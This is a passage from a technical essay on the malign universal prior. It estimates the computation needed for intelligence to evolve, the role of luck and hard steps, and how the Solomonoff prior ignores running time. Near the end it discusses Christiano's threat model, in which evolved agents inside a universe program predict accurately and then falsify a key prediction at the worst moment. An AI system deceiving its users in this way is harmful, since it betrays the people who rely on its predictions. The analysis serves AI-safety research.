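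A simulation can also need far more steps because the reference machine is a classical computer, while the Earth's chemistry follows quantum mechanics. A classical program generally has to store 2^n numbers to describe n particles that each have two possible states. For 300 particles, that is 2 × 10^90 numbers. Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could store about that many bits. A quantum computer can represent the same particles with 300 two-state components. Lloyd and Reilly cite a conjecture by the physicist David Deutsch that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any structure found in nature, but it does not cover classical computers.

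The known general methods for simulating quantum physics exactly on a classical computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. For a whole universe, they would take vastly more than 10^120 steps. Approximations that ignore most quantum effects are much faster and reproduce a good deal of chemistry. A universe program could use such approximations as its laws, and life might still evolve, but the program would no longer describe our universe. A program whose laws are classical from the start, such as a cellular automaton, avoids this exponential growth.

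### Which count to use

An estimate of a universe program's running time should start from the number of simulation steps. For a universe with our physics, the last three rows of the table give this number. The smaller counts describe parts of the Earth's history or help check other estimates. None of the figures includes the extra steps a Turing machine needs to carry out each operation.

| Count | Operations | What it includes | When to use it |
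|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt's conversion | 1.79 × 10^40 | Sunlight, converted at the human body's efficiency | To compare with the evolution anchor, after checking the inputs |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | Animal nervous systems | For engineers who can supply a simple environment |
| Erdil's estimate | 10^45 | Sunlight, after reductions for waste | For a rough estimate of information processing on Earth |
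| Lloyd and Reilly's count | 10^50 to 10^52 | Chemical bonds made or broken by all life | For the activity of living things without their surroundings |
| Landauer limit | 10^54 | Bits that sunlight could erase in a billion years | To test whether another count needs too much energy |
| Atom count | 10^82 | Every atom of the Earth, once per femtosecond for four billion years | For a classical approximation that starts with the Earth and gets its sunlight from outside |
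| Lloyd's estimate | 10^120 | All matter in the observable universe since the big bang | As a minimum for simulating our universe on a quantum computer |
| Exact classical simulation | Possibly far more than 10^120 | The same matter, with its full quantum state | For our exact physics on a classical reference machine; no reliable figure exists |

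## Allowing for luck in the evolution of intelligence

All the counts for the Earth describe a planet where intelligence did evolve. If most planets with life never evolve intelligence, a program that computes one planet after another will usually compute a great many without it before reaching one that has it. The total should include the computation used on those earlier planets.

The existence of humans does not show how often evolution fails to produce intelligence. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, there would probably be none on Earth, so its presence is evidence that it is not so hard. But observers would find intelligence on their own planet however hard it was to evolve, because without it they would not exist.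 This bias is called an observation selection effect.

Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, brains can improve by small steps from the simplest nervous systems to human level, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no series of small improvements leads to them, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligence. In both scenarios, every civilization finds that evolution produced its ancestors, so it can't tell from this observation which scenario it is in.

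### Dividing by the chance of success

Suppose that each planet produces intelligence with probability p, independently of the others, and that computing a planet takes C operations whether or not it succeeds. The first success comes on planet number k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, and the average of k is 1/p. The expected cost is therefore

C/p,

which is log2(1/p) bits more than the cost of one planet.

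| Chance of success p | Added bits | Starting from 10^41 (nervous systems) | Starting from 10^82 (all the Earth's atoms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10^41, or 136 bits | 10^82, or 272 bits |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 10^43, or 143 bits | 10^84, or 279 bits |
| 10^−20 | 66 | 10^61, or 203 bits | 10^102, or 339 bits |
| 10^−1000 | 3,322 | 10^1041, or 3,458 bits | 10^1082, or 3,594 bits |

A success rate of 1 in 100 matters little compared with the other uncertainties. At a rate of 10^−20, luck adds twice as many bits as the choice between the simplest and the most detailed neuron model. At 10^−1000, luck adds so many bits that counting atoms instead of neurons makes little difference.

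The computation C/p is an average. After 1/p planets there is still a 37 percent chance that none has succeeded. Making success 99 percent likely takes about 4.6/p planets, which adds only 2.2 bits.

The value of p has to match where the count begins. The atom count starts with a newly formed Earth, so p is the chance that such a planet ever produces intelligence, including the chance that life begins. The evolution anchor counts only nervous systems. A planet that never gets beyond bacteria adds nothing to that count, so p is the chance that a planet with nervous systems goes on to produce intelligence, which could be much higher.

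Lloyd's figure of 10^120 operations for the observable universe already includes the planets where life didn't produce intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that the observable universe has 10^22 planets with life, and that each produces intelligence with probability p. If p is 10^−20, about 100 of them produce intelligence, and dividing 10^120 by p would count the failures twice. If p is 10^−1000, the program would have to compute about 10^978 regions of that size before one produced intelligence, which would take about 10^1098 operations.

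The usual error is to treat the computation used on Earth as the typical amount needed to produce intelligence, which implicitly sets p, the chance that a planet succeeds, to 1. A calculation makes this error when it includes a total for one planet but leaves out p, and the existence of humans is treated as proof that the total is enough. If the answer would be the same even if only one planet in 10^1000 succeeded, the calculation has ignored luck.

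The same error can make a supposed upper bound too low. The evolution anchor is a generous allowance for engineers only if planets where nervous systems evolve usually go on to produce intelligence. If they rarely do, engineers who copied evolution might have to repeat the whole process many times.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist, and the two leading rules treat p very differently. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the rules with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. One of them learns that their room is among the first ten and wonders how the coin landed.

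Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, the group they consider themselves part of. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 percent are. An observer in one of those rooms should therefore consider heads 100 times as likely as tails, which gives heads a probability of 100/101.

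Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before learning the room number, the person should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning the room number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

Under self-sampling, if the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, the fact that humans evolved is not by itself evidence about p, since every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. But finding sonar on Earth is evidence about how common sonar is on such planets. If the only possibilities are that 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers have sonar, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds in favor of 100 percent by 100.

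Self-indication strongly favors easy evolution. Under Non-hard Intelligence there would be about 10^1000 times as many civilizations like ours, so its odds rise by that factor. If other evidence favored Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be 10^976 to one against it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable. The same rule makes people certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them, if they gave this any positive probability to begin with.

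Self-indication favors values of p that produce more observers who see what humans see, which is a planet on which intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear and a sky without any sign of aliens. These are not simply the highest values, because fewer civilizations might see this if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere. Advanced civilizations might also run simulations containing far more people like us than evolution produces. Once there are enough civilizations to use most of the resources available for computing, additional ones hardly increase the number of such people. Self-indication therefore gives p = 10^−1000 a negligible probability, but allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

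### Abilities that evolved more than once

Anyone who prefers self-sampling can find better evidence in the history of life on Earth than in the existence of humans. The observation selection effect guarantees that the abilities needed for intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that they evolved again in other animals.

Fairly sophisticated thinking also evolved in some lineages separate from ours. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This is good evidence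 that getting from a simple nervous system to fairly sophisticated thinking does not take extraordinary luck, at least on Earth.

However, the luck may have come earlier, in something all these animals share. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use opsins, proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. Nervous systems evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom, and some inconspicuous feature of the early ones may have been very improbable yet necessary for larger brains.

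There could also be a difficult step between crows and humans, since no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool user and driven many species to extinction. Shulman therefore leaves open whether human intelligence is easy to reach from simple animals, requires a hard step beyond the cleverest other animals, or depended on an early brain design that happened to be easy to extend.

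### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of evolution that p is probably far below 1. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, roughly half of the 10 billion years that Carter took to be its habitable lifetime. Yet there is no obvious reason why the time evolution needs should be close to the lifetime of a star. As Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) explain in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Carter considered three possibilities for the average time that intelligence would take to evolve if a planet stayed habitable indefinitely:

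- **Much shorter than the star's lifetime.** Intelligence should then have appeared while the Earth was young, and Carter could think of no reason for a long delay.
- **About the same.** This would be a coincidence between two unrelated processes, so Carter thought it unlikely from the start.
- **Much longer.** Most planets then run out of time. The few that succeed must do so before their star makes them uninhabitable, and they are likely to take a large part of the time available.

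Carter preferred the last explanation and proposed that intelligence depends on a few hard steps. A step is hard if it would take longer, on average, than the planet's whole habitable lifetime. The steps have to occur in order, and each has a small, constant chance per year once the one before it has happened. If n steps would take T1, T2, … Tn years on average, the chance of completing them all within t years is approximately

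p ≈ t^n / (n! × T1 × T2 × … × Tn).

For four steps that would each take 100 billion years, on a planet habitable for 5.7 billion years, p is about 4.4 × 10^−7. If each would take a trillion years, p falls to 4.4 × 10^−11. But the planets that succeed have almost the same history in both cases. According to Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, step number m occurs on average at

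m × t/(n + 1),

which puts the four steps at about 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years.

Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about the people who open all five within one hour. For them, the two easiest locks still take little time, but the other three take about a quarter of an hour each. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would take about as long as the other hard ones.

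The timing does limit the number of hard steps. With Carter's habitable lifetime of 10 billion years, a single hard step fits the Earth's history best. More recent studies estimate that the Earth will remain habitable for only about another billion years, so humans appeared about 80 percent of the way through its habitable lifetime, which fits four hard steps best. If there were seven, only 0.8^7, or 21 percent, of the planets where intelligence evolves would have produced it this early. With 100, only about one in five billion would have. Two hard steps are also unlikely to have occurred close together, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there has probably been at most one in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

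None of this puts a lower limit on p. Four steps are enough to make p equal to 10^−1000 if each would take about 10^259 years on average. The timing rules out a history that depended on hundreds of separate lucky events, but not one that depended on a few extremely difficult steps.

The model also shows that C/p is too high if a planet can be kept habitable for much longer. Because p grows as t^n, extra time on one planet helps much more than extra planets. With four hard steps and p = 10^−20, a planet that stayed habitable a few hundred thousand times as long would probably produce intelligence. The computation needed would then rise by a factor of a few hundred thousand instead of 10^20. An engineer could keep a simulated planet habitable for that long, but in a universe like ours the lifetimes of stars limit the time available.

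### The case against hard steps

In the final version of their paper, published in 2025, Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. These are on average 840 million years apart, roughly as the model predicts. But the main reason to think they were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, which could have other explanations.

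An evolutionary event that seems unique may have happened at other times, with the evidence since lost. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognized that the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, did much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three species of photosynthetic *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If these amoebae had lived and died out a billion years ago, scientists would almost certainly not know about them.

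A successful innovation can also keep an event from happening again. The first organisms to make oxygen by photosynthesis may have outcompeted any others that were beginning to develop the ability. Their oxygen then destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had formed, so life could not easily start again.

The late arrival of humans needs a separate explanation, and Mills and colleagues propose the slow rise of oxygen. Humans need air with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of the Earth's history had passed. Complex cells and animals need much less, but even they probably could not have evolved during the first 52 percent of that history. Carter could not think of a delay of this kind. If it is the right explanation, intelligence may evolve fairly predictably on planets that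 start out like the Earth, and p for such planets could be close to 1.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. In *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), Hanson accepts that any one transition might have had to wait for the right conditions, but objects that this does not explain why the gaps between transitions are about as long as the time the Earth has left. The objection has some force, but the even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems because supporters of the model also use spacing to choose the candidate hard steps.

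Hanson's other objection is that the universe appears empty. He estimates that life spreading visibly through space arises about once per million galaxies. With 10^11 stars in a typical galaxy, that is roughly one star in 10^17. If all the unlikely steps come before intelligence evolves, p is about 10^−17 per star, which adds 56 bits to the estimate for one planet. If civilizations usually die out or don't spread, intelligence could be much more common.

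p could also be low without hard steps. Hanson distinguishes steps that have repeated chances to occur on a planet from those that have only one. For example, a planet either starts with a suitable mass and chemical composition or does not. Needing this one-time luck lowers p without affecting when the later steps occur, so we cannot detect it from the timing of evolution.

Watson combines the two accounts by adding waiting periods to the hard-steps model. If the planet needs Δ years in total to change before the later steps can begin, the average time of the last step becomes

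(n × t + Δ)/(n + 1).

With a delay of 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three. Watson's candidates for the hard steps are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, and the combination of traits that distinguishes humans.

Observations of other planets could help decide between the accounts. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, while Watson expects astronomers to find almost none. Oxygen can also form without life, so detecting it alone would not be conclusive. Detecting it together with a gas it reacts with, such as methane, would be much stronger evidence of life.

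### Selection and blind search

Natural selection could account for most of the evolution of intelligence even if luck on a planetary scale was also involved. In the 2004 book *What is Thought?*, the physicist Eric Baum compared selection with blind search, using a very rough estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived. Shulman and Bostrom give his range as 10^30 to 10^40, and a passage quoted in Palermo's *Book Review* (2020) uses 10^35.

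Blind search tries every possible program until one works. There are 2^n programs of n bits, so 10^35 trials are enough for programs of about 116 bits. With 10^30 trials the limit is about 100 bits, and with 10^40 it is only about 133. Baum estimated that human DNA contains about 80 million bits of useful information. Trying every string of that length would take about 10^24,000,000 trials. A method that needed only n^4 trials would take about 4 × 10^31 for the same length, fewer than the 10^35 creatures.

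This comparison alone does not rule out the possibility that evolution was a blind search. Shulman and Bostrom note that Baum did not consider other planets. With enough planets, blind search would succeed somewhere, and the observers it produced would find only 10^35 creatures in their own past. The timing of evolution is better evidence against blind search, because it is consistent with a few lucky steps but not with thousands. Ordinary selection must have been enough between those steps.

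Selection takes far fewer tries than guessing because it keeps partial successes. Suppose the goal is a particular string of 100 bits. Guessing the whole string takes about 10^30 tries. Selection can instead start with a random string that has 50 bits wrong, flip one randomly chosen bit at a time, and keep the change only if it makes the string more accurate. This takes about 450 tries on average, but it works only if each correct bit helps by itself. If 20 of the bits make no difference until all of them are right, selection cannot guide the search for that group, which takes about a million tries. A hard step may be a place where evolution faces this kind of problem.

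*To a mathematical theory of evolution and biological creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) proved a similar result for evolving computer programs. Each organism is a program that outputs a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. A mutation is a program that takes the current organism and produces a new one. Each mutation of n bits has probability 2^−n. The new organism replaces the old one only if it is fitter. The goal is to reach approximately the largest number that any program of up to N bits can output, which is a version of the Busy Beaver problem.

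| Method | Mutations needed, approximately | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2^N | 10^30 | 10^301 |
| Cumulative evolution with random mutations | N² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Deliberate choice of mutations | N | 100 | 1,000 |

The proof uses the halting probability, which is the chance that a program made of random bits eventually stops. Anyone who knew the first N binary digits of this probability could work out which programs of up to N bits stop, and so find the largest number that any of them outputs. The proof's organisms store an estimate of the probability that is slightly too low. Mutation k would raise the estimate by 2^−k, and succeeds only if the result is still below the true value.

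A designer who tries mutations 1 to N in order therefore gets N digits right in N tries. Random evolution has to wait for each mutation to come up, which takes about k tries for mutation k, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Adding these waits from 1 to N gives a bound of roughly N² tries, or more precisely one that grows as N²(log N)^(1+ε), where ε can be any small positive number. Chaitin proved that random evolution needs no more tries than this, but he did not prove that it must be slower than deliberate choice.

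These growth rates cannot replace the counts of operations on Earth, because they measure the number of mutations and not the computation needed to test them. The model also depends on an oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will stop. Its mutations are unrealistically powerful, since a single mutation can rewrite an entire organism by any rule that a program can express. In earlier work with mutations that changed only individual bits, Chaitin could not prove that random evolution would build on its previous successes.

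## Working out what the universal prior charges for a long run

The universal prior gives a universe program the same weight whether intelligence evolves in it after 10^41 steps or after 10^1000 times as many. But a long run may require extra bits in the program to specify when to start printing, where to look, or how certain chance events turn out. Pointing to an arbitrary event in a run of N steps takes about log2(N) bits, which reduces the program's weight by about as much as dividing it by the running time would.

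### A formula without time

In M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, a program's weight depends only on its length |p|. Filan and colleagues express this as a cost of |p| if the program ever prints x and infinity if it never does. The program must finish printing x in a finite number of steps, but there is no upper limit on that number.

Suppose two 200-bit programs print the same data, one in 10^3 steps and the other in 10^120. At a billion steps per second, the first takes a microsecond and the second about 3 × 10^103 years. The universal prior gives both a weight of 2^−200. It gives a 201-bit program half that weight, even if that program is as fast as the first.

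Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a Great Programmer who computes every possible universe with one short program and has no reason to care how long this takes. The program gives every second step to the first universe on a list, every second remaining step to the second universe, and so on, so universe number k gets one step in 2^k. On a list of all binary programs in order of length, a 128-bit program comes at about position 2^128, so it would run slower than it would alone by a factor with about 10^38 digits, even though the program that runs them all is still very short.

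Schmidhuber concludes that computing all universes takes less information than computing one. Printing the data from a particular universe is no easier, though, because the output channel must then specify which universe to read. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) points out that a program for all universes predicts nothing until this information is added, and that adding it amounts to writing down the laws of physics in the usual way.

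### What costs bits

| Part of the program | What it specifies | Extra bits for a longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | How to compute each state from the one before | None |
| Starting state | What the universe contains at the first step | None |
| Output channel | Which events to print, from when, and how often | Possibly, for a time or place that is hard to describe |
| Random bits | How chance events turn out | Only if the printed data depend on more of them |

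*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates 128 bits for the Game of Life, with only 16 of them for the output channel. Sixteen bits can distinguish at most 65,536 channels, so the estimate assumes that one of the easiest times and places to describe is sufficient.

### Start and stop times

A loop with no exit makes a universe program run forever, and it adds the same few bits to the length of every such program. The universal prior doesn't require a stop time, since the reference machine need not halt.

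Schmidhuber uses a version of the prior that counts only programs that halt after printing the string, so a program has to specify how many bits to print. Filan and colleagues describe a short wrapper that reads a number n, runs another program until it has printed n bits, and stops it. Encoding n takes about 2 × log2(n) bits, or about 40 bits for a million bits of data. The encoding is the same length whether computing the data takes a thousand steps or 10^120.

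Stopping or starting to print at a particular step takes a longer program if the step's number has no pattern. There are 10^41 whole numbers up to 10^41, but fewer than 2^126 programs shorter than 126 bits. Such programs can therefore describe fewer than one in a thousand of these numbers, and a typical number takes about 136 bits. The program also has to mark where the number ends, because the machine reads its input one bit at a time. Following each binary digit with a bit that shows whether another digit is coming doubles the length to about 272 bits. Stating the number of digits first brings the total down to about 151 bits.

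Round numbers take far fewer bits than arbitrary ones. The table gives the length of each number as Python text, at eight bits per character, except for the arbitrary number, which uses the more efficient code.

| Step at which printing starts | Description | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary number near 10^41 | Its binary digits and their count | About 151 |
| Exactly 10^41 | `10**41` | 48 |
| Exactly 10^120 | `10**120` | 56 |
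| A number with about 370 million digits | `9**9**9` | 56 |

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* also points out that doing something 2^10 times can take a shorter program than doing it 2^9 − 1 times. With numbers this small, whether that is true depends on the reference machine. In Python, for example, 511 takes three characters and 1024 takes four. The point is much more reliable with large numbers, because Python can write 10^42 in six characters, as `10**42`, while most 41-digit numbers have no description much shorter than their digits.

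The essay also suggests using Busy Beaver numbers as a timer. A program could run a six-state Turing machine, which takes about 58 bits to specify, and start printing when the machine halts. With the current record holder, printing would start later than any time in the table.

The essay concludes that starting at a large number is not much more complicated than starting at zero. This is true of round numbers, but there are very few of them. Twenty bits can describe at most about a million start times, so if the data have to begin at one particular moment, twenty bits probably can't describe it.

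The number of bits needed to specify the start depends on how precise it has to be rather than on how late it is. If any moment within a period of length W will do, and the universe has run for a time T, describing a suitable moment takes about log2(T/W) bits. In a universe 13.8 billion years old, picking out a period of 300,000 years takes about 16 bits, a particular year 34 and a particular second 59. If the period never ends, describing a suitable moment may take very few bits, since any sufficiently large round number will do.

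These penalties apply to any program that has to start at a particular time. For example, a program that simulates our universe to predict what a person will type also has to specify when the typing begins. If two rival programs need equally precise start times, the penalty cancels when we compare their weights.

### Places and triggers

A machine simulating a universe can take many steps to advance it by one time step. In the atom count for the Earth, four billion years of chemistry take about 1.7 × 10^82 operations but only 1.3 × 10^32 time steps of a femtosecond each. Picking out one of those time steps takes about 107 bits, and picking out one of the Earth's 1.3 × 10^50 atoms takes another 166. The total is 273 bits, which matches log2(1.7 × 10^82) because each operation updates one atom at one time step.

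Every event in a computation happens at some step, and a program can specify the event by giving the number of that step. So no event in a run of N steps takes much more than log2(N) bits to specify, and many take far fewer.

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* gives a figure of 3 bits for picking out the Earth among eight planets and 33 bits for picking out one person among 7 billion. Space and time coordinates take more bits, but still few compared with the differences in how well rival theories predict. The 33-bit figure applies only if the program can already make a numbered list of people. A program that starts from particles or cells has no such list, and the code to recognize a person, which coordinates make unnecessary, could be much longer than 33 bits.

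A program can also avoid specifying a time by reading one cell repeatedly and starting to print after a certain pattern appears there. Beings who controlled the cell could write the pattern whenever they were ready. If the cell behaves like a series of coin flips, a given pattern of k bits appears by chance after roughly 2^k readings. If the program reads the cell 10^12 times before any being could control it, the pattern has to be somewhat longer than 40 bits to make a false start unlikely. In a cell that normally never changes, a much shorter pattern would do.

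### Random bits and luck

In a universe whose laws involve chance, specifying an event with probability p takes log2(1/p) random bits if the data depend on it. Schmidhuber applies this to quantum physics, where a short formula can describe how the wave function changes, but each measured outcome adds information that the formula does not contain. An efficient code uses few bits for likely outcomes and many for unlikely ones, so a history made up mostly of likely outcomes can still be compressed.

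If only one planet in 10^20 produces intelligence, a program can use about 66 bits to include random bits that make the first planet succeed. The program can contain any suitable sequence of random bits, because the probability p already counts all of them.

A program can instead compute one planet after another until intelligence evolves on one of them. This makes the computation about 10^20 times as long, but producing intelligence takes no additional bits. To print something from that planet, however, the program needs a way to identify it. It can include the planet's number, typically around 10^20, or a test that recognizes intelligence.

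| Chance of success | Choosing the random bits | Searching, then giving the planet's number | Searching, then applying a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−20 | 66 bits | About 80 bits | Length of the test |
| 10^−1000 | 3,322 bits | About 3,345 bits | Length of the test |

Giving the number takes slightly more bits than choosing the random bits does, because the program has to mark where the number ends. The length of a test does not depend on p, so a 1,000-bit test would use fewer bits than choosing the random bits only if p were below about 10^−301. Nobody has written a program that recognizes intelligence in raw physics, so we don't know how long one would be. A test for something simpler that only intelligent beings are likely to produce, such as a particular pattern in one cell, might be short.

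If the evolved agents spread until they control a place from which the program was already printing, the program needs neither a number nor a test, and luck may add no bits to its length.

The same shift in bits is possible in a universe without chance events. The estimate for the Game of Life uses 64 bits to specify a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight box. A short routine could instead place all 2^64 such patterns far apart on one enormous grid. This removes those 64 bits, but specifying the region where life developed could take up to 64 bits.

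A calculation of a universe program's length should therefore count luck only once, either as the random bits if the program computes only the lucky planet, or as whatever bits it needs to find the lucky planet if it computes all of them. Under the universal prior, it is a mistake to add log2(1/p) bits merely because the program had to run longer.

### Matching every computable hypothesis

The prior leaves out running time so that it can learn from any data that a computer could generate. One can think of it as a weighted average of hypotheses, each of which assigns probabilities to strings. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* describes the construction. It takes a very large class of hypotheses, which includes every computable probability distribution, and gives each hypothesis μ a weight of 2^−K(μ). Here K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length of the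 shortest program for it. Since each hypothesis is part of the average,

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) × μ(x),

apart from a constant factor that depends on the exact definition. This property is called dominance. If a 100-bit hypothesis gives the data a probability of one in a thousand, the universal prior gives them at least about 2^−100 × 1/1000, however slow the hypothesis is to compute. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* shows that some broader classes contain no hypothesis that dominates all the others.

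Dominance limits how many errors a predictor can make if it always predicts the bit that M favors. Suppose a 200-bit program that uses no random bits generates the data. M then gives every initial part of the sequence a probability of at least 2^−200. Each time the predictor is wrong, M had given the correct bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the data so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most 200 times, because a 201st error would push the probability below 2^−200. The limit is the same whether the program takes 10^3 steps or 10^120.

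For hypotheses that involve chance, Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978. As *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* explains, it compares the prior's predictions with those of someone who knows the true distribution μ. At each step, one takes the difference between the two probabilities for each possible next bit and squares it. The expected total of these squares over the whole sequence, however long, is at most

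K(μ) × ln 2,

again apart from a constant. The proof has two steps. By dominance, the expected value of log2(μ(x)/M(x)) never exceeds K(μ) bits. A standard inequality then shows that the total of the squares is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, times that number.

For a 200-bit hypothesis, the expected total squared error is at most about 139. If M gives the next bit a probability of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5, the squared errors for the two possible bits add up to 0.02. Errors at least this large can therefore occur fewer than 7,000 times on average in an infinite sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that, with probability 1, M's predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the data come from a computable distribution.

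Dividing each program's weight by its running time weakens this guarantee. If a 200-bit program takes t steps to print the data, its weight is (2^−200)/t, and the same argument allows up to 200 + log2(t) errors.

| Steps to print the data | Maximum errors under the universal prior | Maximum errors if weight is divided by running time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 200 | 209 |
| 10^41 | 200 | 336 |
| 10^120 | 200 | 598 |
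| 2^n for n bits of data | 200 | No useful limit |

The last row allows 200 + n errors in n predictions, so it guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues illustrate why such weak dominance is useless with a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability. It assigns 2^−n to every string of n bits, so it is within a factor of 2^n of every hypothesis, yet it never learns anything. Their guarantee for a prior that divides by running time covers only distributions that a computer can estimate in polynomial time. Under that guarantee, the limit on errors for deterministic data grows in proportion to log n instead of staying fixed.

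A slow start matters much less than a running time that keeps growing exponentially. If a universe program takes 10^120 steps to reach its first output and then prints quickly, the limit on errors rises by about 399 and then barely changes until the number of later steps also becomes very large. The guarantee is weaker, but a predictor using the prior can still learn from such a universe.

### Uncomputability

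Because running time doesn't affect a program's weight, nobody can safely discard a program that has printed nothing so far. Suppose someone approximates the prior by stopping every program after 10^40 steps. In the earlier example with three programs that print 0101, this removes program 110, which needs 10^41 steps to print five bits. The probability that the next bit is 0 then falls from 9/11 to 1/3. With longer runs, the estimate of M for a given string can only rise toward the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can move in either direction, and no general method can determine how far it is from its true value.

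Any prior that predicts every computable sequence must be uncomputable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963 by constructing, for any computable predictor, a sequence that it fails to predict. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of the one to which the predictor gives the higher probability. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Filan and colleagues use the same method to show that their prior, which predicts every sequence computable in polynomial time, cannot itself be computed in polynomial time.

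The philosopher Sven Neth argues that this creates a dilemma for supporters of the universal prior. When critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, supporters reply that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so they agree on which events have probability zero. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that the predictions of two such priors almost certainly converge. When critics object that the prior is uncomputable, supporters reply that people can use a computable approximation.

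Neth argues that the two replies do not work together. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives some computable sequence a probability of zero. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, and then the theorem no longer applies. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart later showed that the approximations may even diverge. If one prior gives positive probability to something that the other excludes, the first must also give positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement after both are updated on the same data.

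One could accept only approximations that exclude the same sequences, but this would assume more about the world than that it is computable, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. One could also reply that a person can hold the universal prior itself and use approximations only to calculate what it implies. Neth doubts this, because a physical being or machine can probably represent and act on only a computable prior.

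Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that even a very good approximation can lose most of the guarantee for unlikely hypotheses. They measure an approximation by its extra log loss η, the average number of additional bits it needs to encode sequences drawn from the prior itself. The extra prediction error, averaged over hypotheses by weight, is at most of order η, but for a particular hypothesis μ it can be of order η × 2^K(μ).

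The proof changes predictions only after an unlikely opening string. Suppose the prior gives some string a probability of 2^−30, and an approximation predicts at random for the next million bits whenever it sees that string. This adds at most a million bits of log loss in about one case in a billion, or less than a thousandth of a bit on average. But when the string does occur, the approximation makes a million useless predictions. A universe program of 100 bits or more is also an unlikely hypothesis, so an approximation could be close to the universal prior on average and still treat that program very differently than the prior does.

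Evolved agents have the same problem. The essay *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings inside a computable universe cannot use the universal prior exactly, or simulate anyone who does. They could at most simulate people who approximate it. If the approximations stop slow programs early, a program that computes a universe may have no influence on the result, even though its weight in the exact prior is large.

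### Whether to ignore running time

The best reason for ignoring running time is that the data may come from a process that is slow to compute. Quantum physics, for example, is not less likely to be true just because classical computers are slow to simulate it exactly. Schmidhuber also notes that beings inside a universe cannot tell how many steps the computer takes to produce one moment of their time. They would observe the same things at any speed, so their observations could never correct a mistaken preference for fast programs.

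Running time also depends more on the reference machine than program length does, since changing the machine can double the penalty for running time in bits.

However, the convergence bound does not answer Christiano's argument, because it limits the number of errors and not how much harm they do. A 200-bit hypothesis allows up to 200 wrong predictions, and the proof does not rule out one of them coming at the worst possible moment. Evolved agents could predict accurately for years, then falsify one important prediction, and still stay well within the limit.

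Ignoring running time also gives weight to computations that no real predictor could carry out. A computer that can perform 10^30 operations can't produce predictions from a program that needs 10^41, however short the program is. Schmidhuber himself later proposed a prior that favors fast computations. The breadth of the guarantee is a good reason to ignore running time when defining what an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power should believe, but a much weaker one when making predictions with a real computer, because any method it can run lacks the full guarantee.

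## Working out the charge under priors that penalise running time

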